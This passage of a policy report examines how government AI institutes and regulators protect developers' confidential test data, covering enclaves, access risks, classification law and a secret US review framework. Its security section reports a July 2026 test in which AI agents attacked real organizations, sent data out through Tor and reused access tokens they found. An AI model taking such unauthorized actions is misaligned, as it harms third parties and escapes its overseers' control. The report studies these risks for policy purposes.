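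The Office could instead request the figures under Article 91, if it explained why it needed them to assess compliance. It would probably cite loss of control, one of the systemic risks that developers have to assess, because faster research leaves less time to test each model. The Office already follows the automation of AI research. Uuk reported that the Office included it in a review of technological developments presented to an advisory forum on 16 November.

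Once the Office had the table, the duty to delete would help the developer less than it seems to. The Office could learn little about acceleration from one quarter's figures, so it would need to compare them with earlier ones. It could reasonably argue that it still needed every table it had received.

### Would developers trust a regulator more?

A developer has some reason to prefer a custodian like the EU AI Office, whose secrecy duties are public and bind it regardless of its relationship with the developer. Mandatory reporting also helps a company that wants to be open but fears giving its competitors an advantage, because those competitors must report too.

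Critics of compulsory disclosure argue that companies tell a regulator less than they would tell a research partner. OpenAI's work with British testers in 2025 supports this view, since the company might not have been so open if the testers' notes could later be used to fine it. Under EU competition law, companies must supply facts and existing documents but do not have to admit breaking the law. If courts apply the same principle to the AI Act, companies' lawyers will want to check every answer to the regulator.

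The evidence from Brussels is more mixed. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative", and the European Commission intends to keep using informal dialogue first. But everyone involved knew that fines were coming. The Office found the voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents inadequate. The companies may have held back because the Office is a regulator, or because companies in trouble are wary of disclosing information to anyone. Nobody has published a comparison of what the same developer told the two bodies about the same model.

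The quality of the staff also affects trust, because an engineer is more likely to discuss a partly understood flaw with someone who can help fix it than with someone who will only record it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that the UK institute had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without having any regulation to enforce. They urged the Commission to copy the institute's methods and wanted 100 people in the Office's AI Safety unit.

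Voluntary access therefore works better for finding weaknesses in safeguards, where the two sides have to work together. Acceleration data, a table of three figures, needs little discussion. It is most useful if every company calculates the figures in the same way and sends them every quarter, even when it would rather not disclose them. The UK institute cannot require this, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without submitting it to the institute. The Office can require it, but would still need a way to check that the figures were true.

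Parliament could make it a crime for the institute's staff to leak or misuse a developer's data and still let developers decide what to send. That should not make companies less frank, but a company could still send no figures at all.

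## How can the data be protected from theft and leaks?

Secrecy laws may deter an official, but they will not stop a foreign spy or a thief with a stolen password. An institute can protect data most surely by holding less of it. It can test a model on the developer's computers, or use software that returns an answer without showing the underlying data. Both approaches still expose some information, and neither lets the institute check whether a developer's figures are true.

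### Who would take it, and how

Foreign intelligence services have the most reason to steal model weights, and the time and money to do it. Criminals would probably prefer jailbreaks and passwords, which they can use or sell the same day. Insiders already have access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, cites a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage in 2025. The employee had allegedly stolen information about the hardware and software that Google uses to train its models. Contractors can also leak data accidentally. An Anthropic contractor left a folder open online with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models, though there is no evidence that anyone misused it.

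Testing gives thieves new ways to reach a developer's data, because anyone who steals a tester's login gets access to everything the developer has opened up for the tester. In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that thieves had taken digital keys from Drift, a chatbot that other companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of those companies' data. An institute with logins to five developers' unreleased models would be in much the same position as Drift. Accounts left open after a test are also a danger, because they still work for anyone who finds the password.

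Leaked model weights are the worst loss, because nobody can take back the copies. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model turned up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Transcripts and logs are smaller, but they end up in more places. The record of one successful attack on a model might exist on the tester's laptop, in a cloud provider's logs, in a backup and in a slide emailed to a colleague.

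The model under test may itself be a threat. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a January request for advice from industry, lists among the likely attacks autonomous AI agents that compromise the systems and security measures around them. It also lists the theft of weights and other sensitive data.

### RUSI's ranking of the risks

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI developers, and held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The study covers private testing companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators. However, an institute's testers use the same kinds of access and are targets for most of the same thieves.

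The study's main product is an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps, and "low" that it contributes only a little or indirectly. The ratings are expert judgments informed by research and reported incidents, but companies disclose few incidents, and the study acknowledges that some of the threats are still theoretical. The table shows part of the matrix.

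| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading replies | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Not rated |
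| Test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues ranked write access, the ability to change a model's internals, as the riskiest type of access overall, because an attacker could alter how the model behaves for all later users. They ranked access to prompting and test results as the least risky.

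A government institute should probably use a different order. If it retrains a separate copy of a model for a test, the changes cannot reach the public unless the developer puts that copy into its product. Secrets leak through read access, which the experts rated as riskier than write access for both theft and accidental exposure. Test results also deserve more care at an institute than at a developer, since an institute may hold results from several competing developers.

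The matrix has no entry for acceleration data. The closest entry is test data and results, which the experts thought could reveal a developer's "development trajectory". They rated this a medium risk for helping someone reproduce the developer's capabilities.

The study recommends common terms for levels of access, shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking it, and regular exchange of information about incidents. It also proposes specific controls: logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, records of each testing session, rules for storing transcripts, and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. Contracts should require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. (None of this is exotic. Banks do most of it.)

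Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer and most of the procedural and contractual controls to both sides. That division makes sense while the data stays on the developer's machines. An institute that stores any of the data has to take on some of the technical work itself, because a developer such as OpenAI cannot patch a government server.

### Where to run the test

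In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's servers and the testers send it prompts over the internet. The developer keeps the weights and can cut off access at any time. It can also see the prompts, which is a problem if they contain government knowledge about weapons, or if they end up in the training data and spoil later scores. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of OpenAI's o3. The organizers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested it only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. Remote testers also cannot be sure which model is answering, so a developer could offer a cautious version for the test and sell a different one.

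Testers can instead work at the developer's offices, on its machines. This suits weights and training records, because the files never have to leave the building. But testers could still disclose what they remember, and the developer can watch how they work. Officials also could not normally bring classified questions to an ordinary company office. This kind of access is slow to arrange. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists secure physical facilities and lengthy legal agreements among the reasons outside scrutiny has been hard to expand.

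An isolated government facility keeps the government's questions secret, but the developer has to send a copy of its model to the facility's computers, which have no internet connection. A remote hacker would have great difficulty getting in, so the main danger is theft or leaks by staff. The developer can no longer switch the model off, and would find it hard to confirm that the institute had deleted the copy.

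Isolation is never complete, because testing tools have to go in and results have to come out. Governments control these transfers with cross-domain systems, gateways between networks with different levels of security. In its January request, the UK government asked how to adapt them to AI without slowing it down. It also asked how to prevent unauthorized copying of weights and detect data theft on the fast connections between AI chips. The answers would inform a research program that the government's AI institute runs with its then parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre, so officials evidently did not consider the existing tools good enough.

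### Computing on data that nobody can see

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a list of fingerprints for the software it has loaded. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Before sending anything, the developer and the tester each check that the fingerprints match the software they agreed to run. The developer then sends the model's weights and the tester sends the questions. The enclave runs the test, returns the result and shuts down.

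*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the UK institute tried this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in 2024. The trial used the old model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset as public stand-ins for the secrets. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving.

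The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models, in an enclave. AVERI, an institute that audits AI, used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the testers.

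*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges some gaps in the protection. Google's model relied on proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect. AVERI accepted this because rewriting the code with public components would have taken too much work. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and a Google service verified the chip's signature, so Google supplied both the computer and part of the proof that nobody had tampered with it.

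Even with an independent host, enclaves protect data only if the chip manufacturer and the cloud company don't collude. A British or European body would probably rely on American companies for both chips and cloud services. The largest models also need many chips working together, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details.

### Sending the question to the data

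Both of these pilots ran on OpenMined's software, PySyft, which can also work without an enclave. In that case, the data's owner provides a fake version with the same structure, which a researcher uses to write a program. If the owner approves the program, it runs on the real data, and the researcher receives only the answer. Beers and Toner describe how outside researchers used PySyft to study the French video site Dailymotion. The researchers found that the site's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, without ever seeing the data on what it recommended.

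This leaves the owner in control, sometimes too much. Beers and Toner describe cases in which the owner could reject any question, and they suggest legislation to make companies accept important ones. The owner also needs a careful reviewer, because a badly checked program could hide confidential data in an innocent-looking answer.

The US institute announced its CRADA with OpenMined on 27 March 2026, and the two planned to use PySyft and later tools for the research. NIST gave no timetable or budget. It expected the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including how much they raise productivity. Measuring how much AI speeds up a developer's own researchers would be similar, although NIST did not mention it.

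### A yes-or-no answer about research speed

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a developer is making algorithmic gains at least 1.5 times as fast as a year earlier. In the invented packet described at the start, the true figure was 1.8. The developer would have calculated it from more sensitive records, such as how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed score.

The power needed fell from 100 units to 84.1 over the quarter a year ago, and from 100 to 73.2 this year. Measured in halvings, the earlier fall was log₂(100 ÷ 84.1), or 0.25, and the later one was log₂(100 ÷ 73.2), or 0.45. This year's fall was therefore 1.8 times as fast (0.45 ÷ 0.25).

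The institute could get its answer without seeing any of these numbers:

1. The developer sends a fake table with the same columns and made-up figures.
2. The institute writes a short program that calculates the ratio and prints "yes" if it is at least 1.5, or "no" if it is lower.
3. Both sides read the program and approve it. The developer makes sure that it prints nothing else.
4. An enclave loads the program, and both sides check the fingerprint.
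5. The developer sends the real table. The enclave prints "yes" and erases the table.

The enclave is necessary because a developer running the program on its own computer could change the program or make up its answer. Trask and colleagues explain the same idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances.

Repeated yes-or-no questions can reveal a confidential figure almost exactly, even though each answer reveals little. If the institute knows that the figure lies between 1 and 3, it can ask whether it is above 2 and then, if the answer is no, whether it is above 1.5. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions the institute knows the figure to within about 0.06. The two sides would need to agree on a limit, perhaps one question a quarter with a fixed threshold. Even then, when the answer changes from "no" to "yes",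 the institute would learn roughly what the figure is, because it would have just passed the threshold.

The enclave protects the table of data but not the answer the institute gets from it. That answer is also secret, and the institute has to protect it because an official could leak it just by saying "yes".

### The enclave cannot tell if the table is true

If the developer enters 78 instead of 73.2, the ratio falls to 1.43 and the enclave prints "no". Every fingerprint still matches and the signature is valid, because the approved program did run, even though the number entered was false.

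The developer might be able to understate its progress without lying. It could choose a benchmark on which its progress had been slow, or leave out an experimental method that it had not yet used in a product. An institute could make this harder by keeping its threshold secret, so that the developer would not know how much to understate its progress. But a developer that wanted to look slow could understate it by a large margin.

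Evaluators may also need assurance that a developer's information is accurate, which Bucknall and colleagues treat as a separate need. Beers and Toner expected future versions of OpenMined's tools to include checks against developers deleting logs or swapping one model for another. These checks would help when the institute is testing a model, but less when it is relying on a table that the company's own staff compiled.

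As a precaution, the developer could give the institute a fingerprint of its raw records every week, before anyone knew which figures would matter. An inspector could later tell whether anyone had changed the records, but not whether they were accurate in the first place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes devices, attached to AI chips, that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. This would connect the reported gains to real training runs, if developers agreed to install the devices.

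Otherwise an inspector has to look at the records, perhaps comparing the table with a random sample of experiments and computing bills and interviewing the engineers who ran the experiments. The inspector would then know much of what the enclave was meant to hide. Privacy software can reduce how much data an institute needs for routine reporting, but an institute that wants to verify the figures must still be able to keep some secrets.

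### Which security standards apply?

In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect their systems according to the harm that a breach could do. NIST, the institute's parent agency, writes the standards, which define three levels of possible harm (low, moderate and high) and a set of controls for each. The controls come from a catalog called Special Publication 800-53 and cover matters such as access, logging and backups. A developer's trade secrets would normally count as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that does not qualify as classified. Federal systems must protect the confidentiality of such information at the moderate level or above. Contractors that hold it on their own computers usually have to follow a shorter list of controls, Special Publication 800-171.

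"Moderate" is meant for breaches that would cause serious harm, and "high" for those that would cause severe or catastrophic harm. Stealing a training method might count as moderate, at least from the government's point of view, but stealing a powerful model that lacks safeguards clearly counts as high. An institute that kept such a model on a moderate-level system would be following the wrong standard.

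British departments classify information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Most government work is OFFICIAL, and staff add the marking "SENSITIVE" when fewer people should see it. The OFFICIAL tier is designed to withstand attackers with limited resources, such as activists and most criminals. That is probably adequate for a meeting note about a developer's safeguards, but foreign intelligence services are the most likely to steal model weights, and the SECRET tier is meant to defend against attackers of that kind. Under a program called GovAssure, departments have their most important systems assessed against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework.

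General rules in the US and UK don't guarantee that a developer will be told about a breach. US agencies must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days, and an inspector general or outside auditor reviews their security every year. British organizations must report a serious breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, but only if it involves personal data. Any duty to tell the developer would have to come from the institutes' unpublished agreements with developers.

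### What the UK institute has disclosed

The UK institute described its security engineering team in a July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. The team separates systems from one another, manages logins and encryption keys, and writes plans for detecting and responding to attacks on model evaluations. The institute required the successful candidate to pass Security Check (SC) vetting, the level that British civil servants usually need for regular access to SECRET material. The advertisement also mentioned automated checks "mapped to relevant standards", but didn't name the standards.

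In June, AISI published an engineering playbook, partly to help other organizations build systems like its own. According to AISI, one layer of its platform isolates each evaluation according to its risk, and another sits between its researchers and the developers' models so that the institute can audit how the models are used. An audit trail makes it easier to investigate a leak, but it also gives the institute another set of records to protect.

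The July 2026 incident, in which AI agents attacked real people and organizations during a hacking test, showed how these controls worked in practice. According to UK AISI, the agents were active from 25 to 28 July, and security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reported that the data was going through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment.

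CyberScoop did not report any loss of developers' secrets. But the agents ran on a government research system and sent data out of it, and nobody stopped them for up to three days. If they had found another developer's transcripts or a tester's login there, they could have sent those too. Some of the agents used credentials they came across. One running on GPT-5.6 Sol found access tokens that another agent had left on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used them to try to recover accounts.

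On the day the institute published its report, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at Irregular, a private testing company, where a configuration mistake had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses testers' requests for internet access.

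## What changes when intelligence agencies and the White House are involved?

The US institute is too small to test for every danger alone, so it works with nuclear laboratories, cybersecurity officials and the National Security Agency (NSA). These partners know more about weapons and hacking than a civilian standards agency and have more practice at keeping secrets, but they also have uses for what they learn beyond safety testing. Since June 2026, the NSA's director has had the power to decide which new models deserve early government review, under terms that the White House refuses to publish. In the same month, the administration told the institute to stop publishing its reports on models and made one developer switch off two of its models.

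### Who else sees the test data

In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to jointly develop tests and attack models to find dangerous abilities. Before the institute published its report on OpenAI's o1 that December, specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the tests. Members of the taskforce still work for their own agencies, and NIST has published no rule on whether they can use a developer's data there.

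The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department is the clearest public account of how agencies divide the work of testing AI. NIST signed it on 22 August 2024, a week before announcing its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the memorandum, Commerce negotiates with AI companies for access on behalf of both departments. Energy, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, leads the tests for nuclear and radiological dangers and can run classified tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce leads only unclassified tests, including those for hacking and loss of control over AI systems.

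The Department of Energy shares classified results with Commerce Department staff only if they have security clearances and a need to know. A Commerce official who persuaded OpenAI to share a model might therefore never learn what Energy's nuclear scientists found.

The two departments expected to exchange companies' proprietary information. They left their lawyers to negotiate any agreement needed to protect it, and neither department appears to have published one. The memorandum creates no binding obligations. Universities and private contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not federal employees and the Trade Secrets Act may not cover them. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on the scientists' employment contracts and security clearances.

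### When can the government classify a company's information?

Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets the general rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. It must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence methods, or scientific and economic matters related to national security. Officials must be able to identify the damage that disclosure would do, and they may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

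Transcripts that government testers produce clearly meet the first condition, but a training method that a developer wrote and lent to the institute probably does not. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, and here a company originated it. The government could more easily classify work it had paid the developer to do.

Two statutes go further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anybody creates it, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. By that logic, a model that correctly explained a nuclear bomb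 design would be producing secret information on its developer's servers. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, in return for possible compensation. This act matters less here, because a developer that wants to keep a training method secret is unlikely to patent it.

If the institute classifies its report on a developer's safeguards, the developer can still use what it already knew and change the safeguards, but it may lose the feedback from the tests. Only employees with clearances can read the report, in approved rooms and on approved computers. For example, NSA testers might get past a filter with a technique that the agency also uses abroad, and classify the result. The company's one cleared manager might then know about the flaw but be unable to tell the engineers who maintain the filter. Officials can often avoid this problem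 by writing an unclassified version.

Once records are classified, the public usually cannot obtain them. Exemption 1 of US FOIA covers properly classified records, and judges tend to defer to officials about what would damage national security. In *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), as summarized by the Department of Justice, the main issue was whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Exemption 1 does not require anyone to show that a company would lose money, so it could protect a jailbreak that government testers invented themselves, which the exemption for company secrets might not.

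If a developer sued the government for misusing the developer's data, classification could also hurt its case, because the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep classified evidence out of court.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. It is meant to work like this:

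1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
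4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. NIST's director consulted on the design of the system but is not on the list of officials whom the NSA consults about designations.

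The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that somebody with permission to see the data steals or leaks it), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use could be the most valuable to developers, because American law otherwise sets few limits on use. But the order does not define any of these requirements or mention returning or deleting data. Under Section 5, it also creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer's protection therefore depends on the detailed terms, which the order left to a voluntary framework.

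Section 3 of the executive order does not authorize compulsory licensing of new models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, welcomed this and called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would meet the secret threshold, and that companies could face informal pressure to take part once their competitors had. It advised developers to examine the intellectual-property terms before opting in.

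The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The NSA might take an early look at a harmless model or overlook one whose skills its benchmark did not measure.

### The framework that nobody may read

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

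The companies that attended a White House meeting on the framework agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller developers feared that a system built around a few large companies would favor those companies' models. Semafor reported that in September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document.

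Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already filed US FOIA requests on 7 August, asking four agencies for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days. The White House science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026).

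Protect Democracy sued that day and asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026). According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group sued because it believed the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request.

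On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that officials had to supply:

| Withheld records | Pages | US FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another law forbids release), 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
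| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (company secrets) |

Officials said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August, defending the secrecy on the grounds that the administration did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards. Executive Order 13526 allows this even after someone has requested a document, but a senior official has to direct the decision for each document individually.

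The Exemption 3 claim also looks weak for the framework itself. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government, but government officials wrote the framework.

The government has a better argument for withholding the 28 messages. It says the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Neither institute has reported receiving this kind of developer data, which a White House office holds. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so they were approving partners before they had settled the terms.

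The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused to release the information despite the September agreement. Nobody had reported a court ruling on the exemptions by early December. A developer that was not invited to see the framework cannot compare the framework's confidentiality terms with those in the institute's own agreements.

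### What did the institute stop publishing?

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal revealed a halt to the institute's reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The institute was already losing public visibility. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about the institute's new testing agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

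More reports soon appeared. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute followed on 23 July. NIST has since added advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, was therefore too broad in saying that the institute "has stopped publishing its research".

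The instruction may have been a pause, which would fit the five-week gap before the GLM-5.2 report, or it may have covered only American models. But the institute was already publishing assessments only of Chinese models, so a ban on American ones would have blocked future reports without interrupting anything already under way. No official has published the instruction, so both explanations remain possible.

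The reports also covered less than before. In September 2025 the institute had measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 covered capabilities, security and safeguards. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that the reports no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had asked for such evaluations in its own AI Action Plan. He also asked why the White House had blocked the institute's reports.

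A Republican senator shared Democrats' concern about the halt. Budd (2026) asked the White House in June to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that the institute's public comparisons had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and had given other researchers work to build on.

An American developer might welcome the silence because competitors learn nothing about its models. But outsiders lose one way to check whether the institute's judgments about those models are sound. They also cannot see when officials have overruled the testers.

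### Informal reports to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously. It did not name the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. Critics feared officials would politicize the institute's findings or soften them to please technology companies. Supporters thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money.

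An informal arrangement makes it harder for an institute to track who has developers' confidential information. A formal transfer of the institute would at least require paperwork showing who now held developers' files and for what purpose. But if a tester describes a model's weaknesses to a White House aide over the phone, there may be no record of what the aide learned.

Public access could also depend on which office holds a record. US FOIA applies to some White House offices, including the two that Protect Democracy sued, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that it does not cover the president's immediate staff. A memo that the public could request from NIST might not be available under FOIA if the only copy were in the chief of staff's files.

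### Acting against the owner of the secrets

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. It told the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026). The department later let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

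DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans. The order reportedly covered any foreign national, and a company can't easily check every user's nationality.

Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this. It says only that Section 3 does not authorize compulsory licensing, and it leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged.

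Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials were worried users could get around Fable 5's safeguards with certain prompts. No published account links the order to anything the institute held, and few details have come out. A link is possible, because government testers look for this kind of weakness, Anthropic had given them a record of known vulnerabilities in 2025, and the institute belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau. But officials could also have learned of the problem from the company, another agency or ordinary users.

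The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, began when the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger government systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

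The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

No published account connects the institute's data to this dispute either. The dispute was about contract terms that Anthropic had openly demanded. But the court treated a developer's influence over its model as a risk. If a developer shares its safeguard designs, a government lawyer could present them as evidence of that influence, because they show how the company can change what its model will and won't do.

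Even without proof of misuse, developers may become more cautious with a department that both tests their models and can shut them down. They would probably still share finished models, which the government could examine anyway once they went on sale, but withhold their lists of unsolved problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary system.

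A complete ban on using test data against the developer would go too far. If testers found that a model on public sale would help anyone make a pathogen, and the developer refused to fix it, most people would want the government to step in. Developers could reasonably ask for a written rule on which findings justify intervention, who decides, and whether the company can respond first. The unpublished framework may contain such a rule.

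### The case for the intelligence agencies

The most obvious reason to involve the NSA is that its staff know which attacks work. To judge whether a model has found a new way into a well-defended network, a tester needs to know the existing ways, many of which governments keep secret. Similarly, a civilian chemist could not tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear warhead was correct, and giving the chemist the information needed to check would be illegal. Even Budd, who wanted the institute to publish more, praised the NSA's expertise and asked for the institute and the agency to work together.

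There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and a rival state would learn from a published threshold roughly how capable American models had to be to worry the government.

Intelligence agencies also offer better physical protection. Classified networks and security vetting exist largely to stop foreign spies, and an office with $10 million a year could not build comparable defenses. Leaking national defense information can bring ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. A classified system is the better place for a copy of a powerful model without safeguards or a file of working jailbreaks.

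Data held by an intelligence agency can still be stolen. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also saw a benefit in early review, which gives agencies time to find weaknesses before a model's release.

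The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. Suppose its staff use a new model during the 30 days to discover a flaw in widely used software. The agency could report the flaw, which would make everybody safer, or keep it secret to help its spying. The government has a process for weighing such choices, but the model's developer has no vote in it.

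The Federation of American Scientists proposed that research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess models against the classified standard before the agencies make the final decision, which would add an outside check while keeping the secrecy. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their government contracts restrict outside work. The assessments would take some time and money. The assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

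## How are conflicts of interest handled when staff move between institutes and AI companies?

Most people who can test an advanced AI model well could also get a job building one, and several have worked for both institutes and AI companies. American conflict-of-interest law deals mainly with favoritism and lobbying, and would do little to stop a former tester from using one developer's methods while working for another. British rules account for that risk but are hard to enforce. Neither country's rules help when an institute loses the person who remembers what it promised a developer, and the US institute has had three heads since April 2026.

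### What can go wrong

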